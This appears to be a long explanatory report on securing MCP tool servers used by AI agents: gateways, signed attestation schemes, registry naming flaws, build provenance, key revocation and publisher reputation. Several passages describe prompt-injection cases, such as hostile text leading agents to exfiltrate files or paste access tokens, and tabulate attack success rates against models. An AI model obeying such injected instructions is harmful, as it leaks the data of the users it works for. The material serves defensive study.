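If the invoice company's domain lapsed and a stranger took it over and obtained a valid certificate, the proxy would still send them the real key. But the firm would lose only that key, which it could replace, instead of every key the script could read. Masking also protects only the firm's credentials. In the Claude Cowork attack, the injected instructions supplied the attacker's own key, so hiding the user's key would not have kept the files from leaving.

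### Harm inside a permitted call

A gateway can enforce only the rules someone has written, and many harmful calls look exactly like useful ones. Requiring a supplier's name in a search field is easy, but writing a rule for the body of an email is much harder because a confidential figure may appear in an ordinary sentence.

After the Invariant demonstration, GitHub (2025) added a feature to its own tool server that scans the data in tool calls for credentials such as access tokens, which instructions in public issues and comments can trick an agent into pasting. The free feature covers only calls that involve public repositories. It would probably catch a leaked key, since keys tend to have a fixed format, but a list of salaries doesn't have one, and neither did some of the private information in Invariant's demonstration.

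The gateway's approval also doesn't protect against hostile text in a tool's results, which arrive after the call is approved. The NSA recommends filtering every result before the next component uses it, by limiting its length, searching for forbidden words and detecting prompt injection. An attacker can reword an instruction to get past these filters, so the firm also needs rules on what the agent may do after reading the text. The NSA adds that security proxies designed for MCP are still limited and urges caution with sensitive data.

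Rose and colleagues note that an enforcement point, such as a gateway, can't apply policies beyond its own position in the traffic. A gateway therefore can't control what the invoice company does with a permitted search, or any connections that a local tool server makes by itself. To address this, InfoQ's *Securing MCP in Production* argues for additional controls on the machines that run the tools and on outgoing connections.

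Detailed rules take work to maintain. When Google moved to BeyondCorp, exceptions made the system so complicated that employees found it harder to learn why they had lost access. Osborn and colleagues report that Google responded with clearer messages to employees, training for support staff, and software that traces why a device lost trust and suggests how to restore it. Google gave each exception an owner and an expiry date to hold the people running each service accountable for its exceptions. It also tested its rules before enforcing them. According to Ward and Beyer, software on each computer first recorded traffic the new network would block, and began blocking only on devices where more than 99.99% of the traffic had complied for 30 days. An accounting firm could run a gateway in the same recording mode for a month to find out which rules would stop its bookkeepers from working.

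Calls are hardest to judge when every field is valid but the content is false. Suppose a criminal sends the firm an invoice in a real supplier's name, with a new bank account number. The invoice server returns it, and the agent calls an approved payment tool with the right supplier, the right amount and the criminal's account. The caller has permission and the arguments fit the schema, but a gateway could still catch the fraud by comparing the account number with the firm's own supplier records and holding the payment if they differ. The six agencies recommend human approval wherever a mistake would have serious consequences, and they want the system's designers or operators, not the agent, to decide which actions need it. For a changed account number, the person approving the payment should phone the supplier on a number the firm already had, because the criminal may have changed the one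 on the invoice too.

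## Signed identity for tool servers

A gateway can limit what the accounting firm's agent sends to `mcp.invoices.example`, but it can't show who runs that server or what software is on it. An attestation, which is a signed statement about either of these, can provide some evidence. Someone signs the statement with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm which key signed it and that nobody has changed it since.

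How much an attestation helps depends on what the firm means by "the same tool" it reviewed:

| What stays the same | Evidence | What can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Address | A DNS lookup and a valid certificate for the domain name | The domain's owner, the code |
| Publisher | A signature from a key that only the publisher holds | The code, the publisher's intentions |
| Code | A hash of the package for a local server, hardware attestation for a remote one | Settings, data, and outside services the code uses |
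| Behaviour | Tests and logs of past calls | The next call |

The firm cares most about how the server behaves, but its evidence for this is the weakest. The same code can treat two customers differently or act differently after a certain date, and tests cover only the calls somebody thought to make. Knowing the publisher and the code makes the server's behaviour easier to predict but doesn't guarantee that the prediction is right.

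### Names in the official registry

The July 2026 Model Context Protocol specification recommends that a server include its name and version in every result, but warns that nobody verifies these details and that applications should not rely on them for security decisions.

The official Model Context Protocol (MCP) Registry, which is still in preview, ties each server name to an account or a domain. Under its current rules, a publisher who logs in through GitHub can use names that start with `io.github.` and the account name, such as `io.github.alice/weather-server`. To publish under an organisation's name, a person must be one of its owners on GitHub. Previously, any member could publish under that name and overwrite the organisation's servers.

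A publisher can use its own domain instead. The invoice company would create a key pair and put the public key in a DNS record for `invoices.example`, or in a file at a fixed path on its website. It would then log in by signing the current time with the private key. After that, it could publish under names such as `example.invoices/accounts`, which start with the parts of the domain in reverse order.

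For local servers, the registry also checks who owns the package. Model Context Protocol's *Package Types* requires most packages to contain the registry name of their server. Strangers can't add that name to someone else's package, so they can't claim the package as their own.

According to Model Context Protocol's *Remote Servers*, the registry verifies that a publisher controls a remote server's name but not the URL listed under it. A name based on `invoices.example` can point to a URL on an unrelated domain, and a stranger can list the invoice company's real URL under a different name. A firm connecting its agents to a remote server therefore has to compare the name and URL itself. A shared domain is good evidence that both belong to the same publisher.

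A domain-based name also inherits the weaknesses of domains. If `invoices.example` lapses, its next owner can publish a new key in the DNS record, log in and release an update under the old name. Thottungal Valapu and colleagues recommend protecting names with a second credential, so that control of the domain isn't enough to take over whatever is published under it. The registry's key doesn't provide this protection, because whoever controls the domain can replace the key.

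The MCP Registry checks the DNS record or file at login, which stops a domain's former owner from publishing once they no longer control either. Maven Central, the Java repository, checks a domain only once, and 257 of its namespaces released new versions after their domain registration had ended and before anyone had registered the domain again. The MCP Registry's rules describe no further check on servers that are already listed.

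GitHub names have a similar problem. *Toward Understanding Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (2025) warns that if someone deletes or renames the GitHub account that holds a server's code, an attacker can claim the abandoned name. The attacker could then also take over a registry name based on that account.

The registry's own checks have also failed. GitLab's *CVE-2026-44428* (2026) describes a flaw that let a malicious copy of the registry reuse a GitHub user's login at another registry and publish there under that user's name. NIST's *CVE-2026-45781 Detail* describes how the registry, before version 1.7.9, skipped its ownership check on a container image if the service storing the image returned a "too many requests" error. A publisher could then link their name to an image they didn't control. Refusing the listing until the check succeeded would have been safer.

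Even a correctly verified name shows only who published a server. Under the Model Context Protocol registry's moderation policy, users should assume "minimal-to-no moderation", and the registry doesn't remove servers for security vulnerabilities.

### Attested Tool-Server Admission

Metere's proposal, Attested Tool-Server Admission, adds a signed approval without changing any MCP message. The server publishes a small file at a fixed path on its own domain. The file contains the server's identity, publisher, version, signing key ID and sensitivity level, and can also list the hostnames where the approval is valid. The signature covers all these fields.

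The sensitivity level is the most confidential class of data that the signer considers the server fit to handle. In the default scheme, public data has rank 0, internal data rank 1 and confidential data rank 2, with three higher ranks above those. A server at level s may receive data at level r only if

rank(s) ≥ rank(r)

If the accounting firm classes its ledger as confidential, the invoice server needs a rank of at least 2.

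The agent application holds a trust root, which is the set of public keys whose signatures it accepts. For each key, the trust root also lists the sensitivity levels that the key's owner may approve. In the strict version of Metere's system, the application locks the trust root at start-up, so nobody can add a key while the application is running.

Before using a server, the application fetches the file and makes eight checks in order. It refuses the server if any of them fails:

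1. The file is readable and describes an MCP server.
2. It contains a signature and names the signing key.
3. That key is in the trust root.
4. The key has not expired.
5. The trust root allows the key to approve the stated sensitivity level.
6. The signature matches the contents.
7. The level is high enough for the data.
8. If the file lists hostnames, the server's hostname is one of them.

The fifth check prevents a signer trusted only for low-risk servers from approving a server for confidential data. The last check prevents the currency converter from using a copy of the invoice server's file on its own domain, because the converter's hostname isn't on the list and adding it would invalidate the signature. If the signer leaves the list out, though, the file is valid at any address.

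Even after a server passes these checks, the application can call only the tools on a separate list that the firm keeps for that server. If the list contains only `find_invoices`, the application refuses a call to `delete_invoice` before contacting the server, even if the server advertises that tool. The application also repeats the checks on the signed file at every call, so it can refuse a server that passed earlier.

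An organisation can run the system in a strict mode, which refuses a server that fails verification, or in a permissive mode, which warns and lets the application continue. Both modes log every decision. Each log entry depends on a hash of earlier ones, so an auditor can detect a deleted entry.

The design has a weakness when a domain changes hands. The signed file is public and doesn't contain a key belonging to the server, so a stranger who takes over `invoices.example` can save the old file and serve it from the approved hostname. All eight checks would pass, because the signature is genuine and the hostname is on the list. The file has no expiry date of its own, so it could remain valid until the signer's key expires.

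On a closed network that also requires certificates from its own authority, the stranger would fail that separate check. On the open internet, the signer could solve the problem by including the server's public key in the file. A stranger could still copy the file, but wouldn't have the private key needed to use it. With the key in the file, the signer would have to issue a new file whenever the server changed its key.

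### Tests of the admission system

Metere ran 48 tests on the system, then a larger campaign with a small open model, Llama 3.2, as the attacker. Over 1,500 rounds, the model tried to get past the closed tool list by altering the names of permitted tools. It added spaces, misspelled names, substituted look-alike letters, and attached second commands. The model produced 27,025 distinct names, and the application refused them all without sending anything over the network. In another 1,500 rounds, the model forged signed files, and the application refused all 14,378 distinct forgeries that it could read.

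These results confirm that the code compares names exactly and verifies signatures. They are weaker evidence than the number of attempts suggests, because most attempts repeat the same two tests. An altered name doesn't match a permitted one, however clever the alteration, and the model had no private key to make a valid signature. Metere acknowledges that the result doesn't depend on the quality of the attacking model. The smaller set of tests was more useful because it exposed a weakness in how an earlier version tied files to hostnames, which Metere then fixed.

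The tests don't cover an approved server that misbehaves. If `find_invoices` secretly copied every query to a stranger, the signed file would still be valid and the tool would still be on the list. Metere leaves this to other controls. Metere's company, Enclawed, ships the system, so the vendor tested its own product, but the 48 basic tests are public and anyone can rerun them.

Metere's main example is a connection to Google's Gmail server. Google doesn't publish the signed file, so the application skips that check and relies on a signed local description of the connection and a closed tool list. In a live test, the application sent a permitted call to Google's server and blocked one that wasn't on the list. This is evidence for the tool list but not for the signed file, which would require outside publishers to cooperate.

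The latest Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification doesn't provide a standard format for such a file. Its July 2026 changelog lists several improvements to how users log in, but no server attestation. The same revision removed the opening handshake, which Metere had suggested as a second way to deliver the file. Publishing the file on the server's domain still works. An MCP security group now includes signed assertions and trust roots in its work on requirements, so a standard may come later.

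### AttestMCP and its certificate authorities

*Breaking the Protocol* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) proposes a certificate system called AttestMCP. An authority issues each server a certificate listing the MCP features the server may offer, such as tools or data files. The application can then refuse a server that tries to use a feature its certificate doesn't list.

Maloyan and Namiot consider three ways to organise the certificate authorities. A single central authority would be simple and could revoke certificates easily, but everyone would depend on it. A web of trust, in which participants vouch for one another, has no central authority to fail, but users have to judge who is reliable. They choose a federation in which companies such as Anthropic, Cursor and JetBrains run authorities for their own products and recognise one another's certificates. This spreads responsibility but requires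 competitors to coordinate.

A commercial publisher gets a certificate by adding a DNS record to its domain, so a new owner of a lapsed domain could get one too. An open-source publisher proves control of a package account, and the certificate authority also verifies the maintainer's identity.

AttestMCP also checks individual messages. Each carries a timestamp, a random number and a code calculated from the message and a secret key. The application can use these to reject altered or repeated messages. This gives better protection than a signed certificate alone, because a stranger who copied the certificate wouldn't know the secret key. However, the application and the server first need a safe way to agree on the secret key, and the paper's example certificate has no field for a key.

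Maloyan and Namiot tested 847 attack scenarios with five tool servers and three models from 2024: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B. These are the shares of attacks that succeeded:

| Attack | Ordinary MCP | AttestMCP |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile text in retrieved data | 47.8% | 18.4% |
| Manipulated tool responses | 52.1% | 14.2% |
| One server influencing calls to another | 61.3% | 8.7% |
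| A server sending its own prompts to the model | 67.2% | 11.3% |
| All attacks | 52.8% | 12.4% |

It isn't clear how much of the improvement comes from certificates. AttestMCP also restricts data passing between servers and labels prompts that come from a server, and Maloyan and Namiot tested all these measures together. It also isn't obvious how a certificate alone would stop hostile text in a support ticket.

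In a separate comparison, Maloyan and Namiot got the 8.7% figure by blocking all data flow between servers, and agents then completed only 61.8% of their tasks, down from 94.2%. With AttestMCP's stated default, which asks the user for permission instead, 31.7% of cross-server attacks succeeded and agents completed 87.4% of their tasks. If the main results used the stricter setting, they overstate the protection a typical user would get.

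Server-written prompts will also matter less because the July 2026 MCP revision deprecated the feature that allows them. The other rates could be quite different with current models. Maloyan and Namiot did not test attackers who knew about AttestMCP and tried to get around it, and they note that it doesn't stop an authorised server from sending malicious content.

The checks added a median of 8.3 milliseconds to a message, or 2.4 milliseconds once the application had stored the certificate, so speed isn't a serious obstacle. Adoption is a bigger problem. Maloyan and Namiot expect that if most servers remain unsigned, users will choose the setting that accepts them with a warning, which would remove most of the benefit.

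### Signed build records

The firm can pin a local server's code by its hash, but a hash doesn't show where a package came from. Signed build provenance links the package to its source code.

Sigstore, an open-source project for signing software, offers a common way to do this. Suppose the invoice company also publishes a local version of its server. When it releases an update:

1. An automated build service makes the package from one commit, a recorded version of the source code.
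2. The build service proves its identity to Sigstore's certificate authority and receives a certificate that is valid for about ten minutes.
3. It signs a statement containing the package's hash, the source repository and the commit.
4. Sigstore records the signature in a transparency log, a public list that anyone can inspect and that nobody can quietly edit.

Before installing the package, the firm's software compares the package's hash with the one in the statement, verifies the signature and the log entry, and checks that the build came from the invoice company's repository. The last check is essential because an attacker can get a valid statement for a package built from their own repository.

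The publisher doesn't have to store a signing key, because the build service creates a new one for each release and then discards it. The publisher can also watch the log for releases it didn't make.

Checking a package's provenance could stop an attacker who steals the password to the package account and uploads a tampered copy. It wouldn't stop an attacker who changes the source code, or a malicious publisher. The developer of `postmark-mcp` could have published truthful provenance for the version that copied users' emails. Investigators could have used it to find the added line, but only if the developer had also made the source public.

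Provenance can show that the invoice company built a certain package, but the firm can't tell whether the remote invoice service at `mcp.invoices.example` is running it.

Sigstore is free, and the npm and PyPI package registries accept its provenance statements, so many publishers of local tool servers could add them with a small change to their build settings. The official MCP Registry doesn't require these statements. It does require a hash for one package format, but leaves agent applications to check it before installation. Docker (2025) goes further and ties every tool server it builds for its catalogue to a specific commit.

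Common installation habits lag behind these tools. Maloyan and Namiot surveyed 127 installation guides for MCP servers and found that 73% told users to run code directly from a GitHub URL without checking its integrity.

### Workload identity

SPIFFE, short for Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone, is an open standard for identifying running programs. The invoice company could give its server the identity `spiffe://invoices.example/accounts`. Software on the machine would check facts about the program, such as which account started it and which cloud machine it is on, and issue it a certificate. These certificates typically last about an hour and renew automatically. The program proves it holds the matching private key whenever it makes a connection, so a copied certificate is useless without that key.

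Signed identity works best inside one organisation, which knows what programs it runs and can decide which ones should get an identity. The invoice company's database could accept requests from the real invoice server and refuse those from a forgotten test machine, even if both had approved IP addresses.

The accounting firm would learn less. A valid certificate would show that the invoice company's identity system recognises the program on the other end. The firm would have to trust the company to set up that system correctly, and the certificate wouldn't show whether the program is safe.

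The firm would also need the invoice company's root keys, the public keys used to verify its certificates. If the firm received them during the review, a stranger who later took over the domain couldn't produce a valid certificate. But organisations that use SPIFFE together often download updated root keys from a URL. If only an ordinary web certificate protects that URL, the domain's new owner could also supply new root keys.

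SPIFFE software is free, but someone has to run the identity service and install a component on each machine. That makes sense for a publisher with hundreds of servers but is a lot of work for one with two. Metere suggests SPIFFE as one possible source of keys for a trust root, and MCP neither requires nor prevents its use. For agent tools, SPIFFE is probably most practical between a company's own gateway and its internal tool servers.

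### Hardware attestation

Hardware attestation gives the firm direct evidence about code running on somebody else's machine. It requires a processor that can isolate a virtual machine and sign a report about what it loaded. The invoice company would rent such a machine from a cloud provider, and a connection would work like this:

1. When the virtual machine starts, the processor calculates a hash of the software it loads, called a measurement.
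2. The accounting firm's application connects and sends a random number.
3. The processor signs a report containing the measurement, the random number and a hash of the server's TLS public key. The signature traces back to the chip's manufacturer.
4. The application verifies the signature, compares the measurement with the one the firm approved, and checks that the TLS key is the one used for this connection.

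The random number prevents the server from replaying an old report, and including the TLS key prevents a different machine from presenting a genuine server's report as its own. If a stranger took over the domain and ran different software, the report would contain the wrong measurement and the application would not send any data.

The report identifies the code but not the people running it, so a new owner could run an identical copy and pass. The measurement is also a number, so the firm needs to know what code it stands for. The invoice company could publish its source code in a form that anyone can rebuild to get the same measurement, or it could pay an auditor to inspect the code. Many commercial publishers would be reluctant to publish their source code, and an audit requires trusting the auditor.

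Even correctly measured code can cause harm. It might load new instructions from elsewhere after starting, or send invoices to an unprotected database as part of its normal work. Someone with physical access to the machine may also be able to defeat the protection. Researchers have done this by extracting the keys that sign these reports. This matters most if the firm is worried about the publisher and the publisher owns the hardware.

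A busy service also faces practical problems. Since July 2026, any copy of an MCP server can answer any request, so every copy needs its own valid report. If a content delivery network decrypts the traffic first, the TLS key will belong to that network instead of the measured machine, and the last check will fail. Every software update changes the measurement, so the firm would have to approve each update or rely on someone else to approve it.

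The major cloud providers already rent suitable machines, so the hardware usually costs less than the software work. The publisher has to make its builds repeatable and publish their measurements, and the agent application has to verify the reports. The July 2026 MCP specification has no standard message for these reports, so the two companies would have to agree on their own method. A bank might demand this from a supplier that handles its customers' records, but a small accounting firm probably lacks the influence to get it from an invoice service.

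### Stolen keys and revocation

In Metere's system, someone who stole a trusted signer's key could approve a malicious server on any domain, up to the sensitivity level that the trust root allows for that key. The system has no way to revoke a signed file or announce that a key has been stolen, and Metere lists both as future work. A firm using the system could remove the key from its own trust root, but the strict version locks the trust root at start-up, so the firm would have to restart the application for the change to take effect.

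Keeping the signing key off the tool server reduces the damage from a break-in. An individual draft submitted to the IETF proposes signing each tool definition as well as each message. If an intruder took over the invoice server and rewrote the description of `find_invoices`, pinning would show the firm that the text had changed, and a missing or invalid signature would suggest that the publisher hadn't made the change. But if the key were stored on the same server, the intruder could sign the new description.

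The time a thief has to use a stolen key is the smaller of two periods:

min(R, D + A + P)

R is the time until the key or certificate expires. D is how long somebody takes to notice the theft, A is how long the authority takes to revoke the key or certificate, and P is how long the revocation takes to reach applications.

Maloyan and Namiot propose that emergency revocation take no more than four hours and that applications receive updates every hour. That limits A + P to about five hours, but D can be much longer. In the Salesloft case, revocation came 12 days after the thieves began exporting data.

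A short certificate lifetime limits the damage from a stolen key even if nobody notices the theft. A key stolen at a random point in its certificate's life has, on average, half that life left, which is six months for the one-year certificate in Maloyan and Namiot's example and 30 minutes for a one-hour SPIFFE certificate. A short lifetime doesn't help if the intruder is still on the machine, because they can take each new key as it arrives.

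Experience with web certificates supports short lifetimes, because revocation works well when someone requests it promptly, but that rarely happens. Thottungal Valapu and colleagues found that certificate authorities revoked few of the certificates that outlived a domain's registration. When they did revoke one, they usually did so early, removing a median of 82 days of remaining validity. Even after someone else had registered the domain, they revoked only 11.6% of these certificates.

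Replacing a key also means withdrawing the old one everywhere. The MCP Registry accepts any valid login key it finds in a domain's DNS records. If the invoice company adds a new key but forgets to delete the stolen one, the thief can still log in and publish updates. When a server is removed from the registry, the registry marks it as deleted but usually keeps its details available, and it is up to other catalogues to remove their own listings.

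### Who decides which signers count

Software can easily verify a signature, but someone has to decide whose signatures to accept. Metere leaves that choice to each organisation. The development version of the system comes with three signers, including one that can approve servers for highly sensitive data. Production users are supposed to replace these signers with their own. An organisation that kept the defaults would be accepting the signers supplied with Enclawed instead of choosing its own.

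In Maloyan and Namiot's federation, the companies that make agent applications would decide which publishers to certify. They already distribute the software, so they could include their certificate authorities in it without asking users to do anything. But some also sell tools that compete with those of the publishers they would certify. A publisher rejected by one company could apply to another. This protects against unfair decisions, but it also lets publishers go to the least careful authority, whose standard then applies to everyone who accepts its certificates.

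The official registry makes few of these judgements. According to its Model Context Protocol documentation, marketplaces are expected to add their own checks and ratings, and agent applications are expected to use those marketplaces instead of reading the registry directly. GitHub runs one such marketplace, and its *How to find, install, and manage MCP servers* tells publishers to list their server in the official registry first, then email GitHub to request inclusion. Microsoft's *MCP Security Gateway* describes a gateway that verifies a server's identity and also requires a minimum trust score before allowing access to its tools.

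A firm with only a few outside tool servers may not need an authority. During its review, the firm could ask the invoice company for a public key and record it with the contract. Its application would then accept the server only if the server proved it held the matching private key. This check would protect the firm if the domain or IP address passed to a stranger, and no outside authority could approve a substitute. It wouldn't reveal a sale in which the new owner received the key with the business, so the contract should also require the invoice company to announce any change of ownership.

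## Reputation of tool publishers

The accounting firm can use the public key recorded alongside its contract to confirm that it is still connected to the invoice company, but not that the company should be trusted with its data. Identity establishes who a publisher is, while reputation is a prediction of what it will do, based on its record. A publisher that registered its domain yesterday can have a valid identity but no reputation. It can't have a reputation without an identity, because a record has to belong to someone. For the reputation to be useful, that identity must also be hard to replace. If a publisher can abandon a bad record by taking a new name, a clean record is weak evidence of how it will behave.

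### Sybil attacks

In a Sybil attack, one person or company pretends to be many. For example, if a directory ranks tool servers by user reviews, the publisher of a bad currency converter can open 200 accounts and write 200 good reviews. Douceur argued in *The Sybil Attack* that a large open network can't reliably prevent such attacks unless a central authority certifies that each identity belongs to a different party.

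Without such an authority, a network could require every stranger to complete a task that uses up some resource, such as a computational puzzle. An attacker with 50 times the computing power of the weakest honest participant can then pass as 50 participants. If the puzzles don't all arrive at once, the attacker can solve them one after another and pass as any number. The network could instead accept strangers whom existing members vouch for. But if it requires only three members to vouch for a stranger, an attacker with three accepted identities can use them to add as many more as they like.

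Some systems seemed to avoid the problem by identifying participants by IP address or domain name. Douceur pointed out that these systems "implicitly rely on the authority of a trusted agency", such as ICANN, which coordinates internet names and addresses. They can therefore break when the way that agency's addresses work changes. A directory that accepts one review per IP address has this weakness, since Pauley and colleagues obtained 1.5 million cloud addresses for about $2,000.

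### Cheap pseudonyms

*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) models what happens when anyone can change their name for free. Players meet in random pairs, and each either cooperates or cheats. Two cooperators get 1 point each, and two cheats get nothing. A cheat who meets a cooperator gets 2 points, and the cooperator loses 1. Everyone can see the full history of every name.

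Cooperation can last when names are permanent, because players can punish anyone who cheated in the previous round. If players can change names freely, a cheater can take a new name and look like an innocent newcomer. The players' best response is to treat newcomers worse at first. Established players sometimes cheat newcomers, who put up with it because they will get better treatment later. This gives established players a reason not to cheat and start again under a new name, since they would have to go through the same treatment a second time.

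This arrangement wastes some cooperation, and its cost falls mainly on honest newcomers. Friedman and Resnick proved that nothing else does significantly better in a large population where people occasionally make mistakes. If a fraction α of the players leaves each round, the best achievable average score is

1 − α/(2 − α)

With a tenth of the players leaving each round, that is about 0.95 points, compared with 1 under permanent names.

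Anyone with a GitHub account, which is free, can publish tools in the official registry under a name based on that account. Customers therefore have good reason to distrust a new publisher, even if most new publishers are honest.

Friedman and Resnick proposed a way to let members of a community stay anonymous while preventing them from returning under a new pseudonym with a clean record. An intermediary would check each person's real identity and certify one pseudonym per person for each community, using a cryptographic method that keeps the intermediary from seeing which pseudonym it certified. This would be harder to apply to companies, because one person can own several.

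### A score for past behaviour

Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, gave a simple rule for turning reports into a prediction. After r good reports and s bad ones, the estimated chance that the next transaction will go well is

(r + 1)/(r + s + 2)

A publisher with no reports scores 0.5. With no bad reports, a publisher scores 0.9 after 8 good ones and 0.99 after 98. The rule gives a long record more weight than a short one.

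A reputation score based on past results works well for accidental failures. If an invoice server fails on about one query in 50, it will probably keep failing at about that rate. But the calculation treats the publisher's behavior as constant, and a dishonest publisher can choose when to change. A reliable company and a thief who is waiting for more customers can both have 98 good reports. The developer of `postmark-mcp`, for example, released 15 working versions before the one that copied users' emails.

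Jøsang and Ismail describe a case in which three men tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had earned good ratings by praising each other and making honest sales first. The buyer became suspicious just before paying.

The score is also slow to fall. After 98 good reports, one bad report lowers it only from 0.99 to 0.98, and it takes 99 bad reports to bring it below 0.5. Jøsang and Ismail therefore suggest a forgetting factor, which shrinks the weight of all earlier reports each time a new one arrives. If each new report cuts the old weights by a tenth, seven bad reports in a row bring the score below 0.5. But a long honest record then counts for less, and 98 good reports would give a score of only 0.92. Customers can react sooner after a publisher turns dishonest, though the first one harmed still gets no warning.

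### When betrayal pays

A publisher's future income is a better guide to its incentives than its score. Suppose the invoice company earns v a month from its tool server. Let d be the continuation factor, which is the value today of a dollar expected next month, allowing for the chance that the business closes before then. If the company stays honest, its income after this month is worth

dv + d²v + d³v + … = dv/(1 − d)

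If a betrayal would end the business, the company profits from it once the one-off gain exceeds the present value of the future profits it would lose. With a monthly profit of v = $1,000 and a monthly discount factor of d = 0.99, that value is $99,000. If 100 customers each pay $10 a month, the company would have to steal an average of more than $990 from each. A single diverted supplier payment could be larger than that.

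The threshold drops quickly in less favourable conditions:

| Situation of a publisher earning $1,000 a month | Betrayal pays above |
|---|---|
| Customers are certain to find out and leave | $99,000 |
| Customers have an even chance of finding out | $49,500 |
| The business is failing, so d is 0.9 | $9,000 |
| The publisher can return under a new name and regain its income after six months | about $5,800 |

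A publisher with 98 good reports scores 0.99 in all four situations. The bottom row also shows why easily obtained pseudonyms matter so much, since a publisher that can start again under a new name loses only a few months' income.

The calculation assumes a publisher that cares only about money. Most people also have scruples and fear prison, which raises the threshold. But the threshold is close to zero for an intruder who has taken over the server, because the publisher, not the intruder, would lose the income.

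### What directories check

Many users probably treat a listing in a well-known directory as a sign of good reputation, but directories check different things. Anthropic automatically scans each submitted connector (its term for a tool server that users can add to Claude) for compliance with its policies. It then lists the connector, by default with the label "Community". It may also pick connectors that seem especially useful and give them a "Verified" review, in which reviewers test whether each tool works.

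Anthropic says that verification "isn't a security audit" and that the developer can change the tools afterwards. Once a user connects a Community server, its tools have the same access as any other connector's. Anthropic also does reviews after listing and can require a developer to fix problems. A functional test can find broken tools, but an email tool that also sends a copy to a thief would probably pass, because the email still reaches its recipient.

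The official MCP Registry checks who controls a name but not the code published under it. It removes only illegal content, malware, spam and completely broken servers.

Every night, an automated process at Docker checks the servers in its catalogue for newer source code and opens public requests to update the pinned versions, so that others can inspect the changes. Docker also runs automated audits and assigns trust levels to publishers.

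Smithery began running a scanner from Invariant Labs on every listed server in April 2025, according to *Registry-level MCP security* (2025), and shows the results on each server's page. The scanner examines tool descriptions, so it would not have revealed the flaw that GitGuardian found in Smithery's hosting less than two months later.

| Directory | Main check | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
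| Anthropic, Community | Automatic policy scan | Most problems that need a close review |
| Anthropic, Verified | Functional test of each tool | Hidden behaviour and later changes |
| Official MCP Registry | Control of the publisher's name | Harmful code |
| Docker's catalogue | Recorded source version, automated audit | Harm that the audit doesn't recognise |
| Smithery | Scan of tool descriptions | Harmful code behind an innocent description |

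Download counts and domain age are weaker signals still, because automated systems inflate download counts and attackers can buy old domains.

A professional appearance is also easy to produce. Dumbris (2026), in *341 Malicious Skills, Zero Registry Checks*, reports that in three days in January 2026 an attacker uploaded 341 malicious skills with plausible names and professional documentation to ClawHub, the skill registry for the OpenClaw agent. This is one developer's account, and it concerns skills, not tool servers. Kraishan's scan of tool servers found no overt poisoning in public code, but the share of malicious servers, especially remote ones, is uncertain.

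### Fake stars on GitHub

GitHub users can give a code repository a star to bookmark it or show approval, and developers often use the number of stars to choose software. Sellers offer stars in batches, usually of 50 or 100. *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub* (He, Kapravelos and colleagues, 2024) reports a search for such stars in GitHub's public activity records from July 2019 to December 2024.

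The researchers looked for accounts that starred a single repository and then did almost nothing else, and for groups of accounts that starred the same repositories within the same short periods, as a seller's accounts would when filling orders. Popular repositories also receive some fake stars, perhaps because sellers star them to make their accounts look normal. The researchers therefore counted a repository as having a fake-star campaign only if it had a sudden spike in which most of the new stars looked fake.

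One study found about 6 million suspected fake stars on GitHub and 18,617 repositories with fake-star campaigns. The practice grew sharply in 2024. In July of that year, about one in six repositories that received at least 50 stars had such a campaign. Most of the repositories with campaigns appear to have offered malware disguised as pirated software, game cheats or cryptocurrency bots. One program that stole cryptocurrency had 111 stars, at least 109 of them probably fake.

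The researchers couldn't prove that any individual star was fake, but two checks support their method. It found 81% of the repositories in a malware campaign that others had already identified. About 90% of the repositories it flagged for fake-star campaigns had disappeared from GitHub by January 2025, compared with 5% of a random sample.

He and colleagues found that fake stars attracted real attention for less than two months and then became a liability. That short window doesn't protect the accounting firm, because malware can do its damage in a day. Of the software packages linked to repositories with fake stars, 70% had no other public package depending on them. The number of dependent projects may therefore be a better signal than stars, although an attacker could fake dependent projects too.

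The data end a month after Anthropic released MCP, so they don't show how many tool servers have bought stars. But AI projects were the largest category after spam and phishing among the surviving repositories the researchers examined.

### ERC-8004

*ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) is a proposed standard for sharing the identities and reputations of AI agents on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together. The first draft appeared in August 2025, and the system went live on the Ethereum blockchain on 29 January 2026. The standard is meant for agents that offer services to one another, but an entry can also include the URL of an MCP server.

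The design has three registries:

- **Identity.** A publisher registers an agent and receives a digital token. The token points to a file that describes the agent and lists the addresses where others can reach it.
- **Reputation.** A client posts a number about the agent, with optional tags such as "uptime". Other clients can ask for an average, choosing which reviewers and tags to include.
- **Validation.** Independent checkers record whether the agent did its work correctly. A checker might repeat the job, for example, and lose a deposit for a false result.

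Registration grew quickly. An updated version of *Web3 x AI Agents* (2025) counts 530,266 registrations on 16 blockchains and 505,567 pieces of feedback by 1 September 2026. But the feedback came from only 21,872 addresses, and on one blockchain it all came from a single address.

*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined the system on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026. Only 3% of registered agents on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had a valid file that listed a service. Most of the others were placeholders.

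Reviewers in the reputation data used incompatible scales. The tag "review" covered both scores out of 5 and scores out of 100, and some reviewers entered an agent's revenue in dollars. At least 98.7% of the feedback on each blockchain included no evidence that the reviewer had paid the agent or given it a task.

The registry's average is also easy to manipulate because it accepts almost any number. If an agent has n ratings with an average of m, an attacker can move the average to τ with one rating of

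(n + 1)τ − nm

The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings and an average of 99.9. A single rating of about −155,000 would bring that average to zero. Limiting ratings to the range from 0 to 100 would prevent this, but the typical agent would still need only one more perfect rating to reach an average of 90, and posting that rating on Base costs about a quarter of a cent.

To look for Sybil attacks, Xiong and colleagues traced the money that first funded each reviewer's account. They flagged 73.5% of reviewers on Ethereum, 59.2% on BNB Smart Chain and 90.6% on Base because their accounts shared a source of funds with others. A shared source doesn't prove a shared owner, but the largest groups also gave the same scores and tags to many agents in turn. Without the flagged feedback, 86.8% of the rated agents on Base would have no ratings.

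The designers didn't claim that the raw average was trustworthy. A version of the specification published by Ethereum warns that Sybil attacks are possible and leaves it to others to build systems that rate the reviewers. Xiong and colleagues found that no such systems had emerged, and that the blockchains they studied had no working validation registry, the strongest of the planned checks. The typical agent on Base had received only about 70 cents in payments, so these results don't show how hard attackers would work to fake a valuable reputation.

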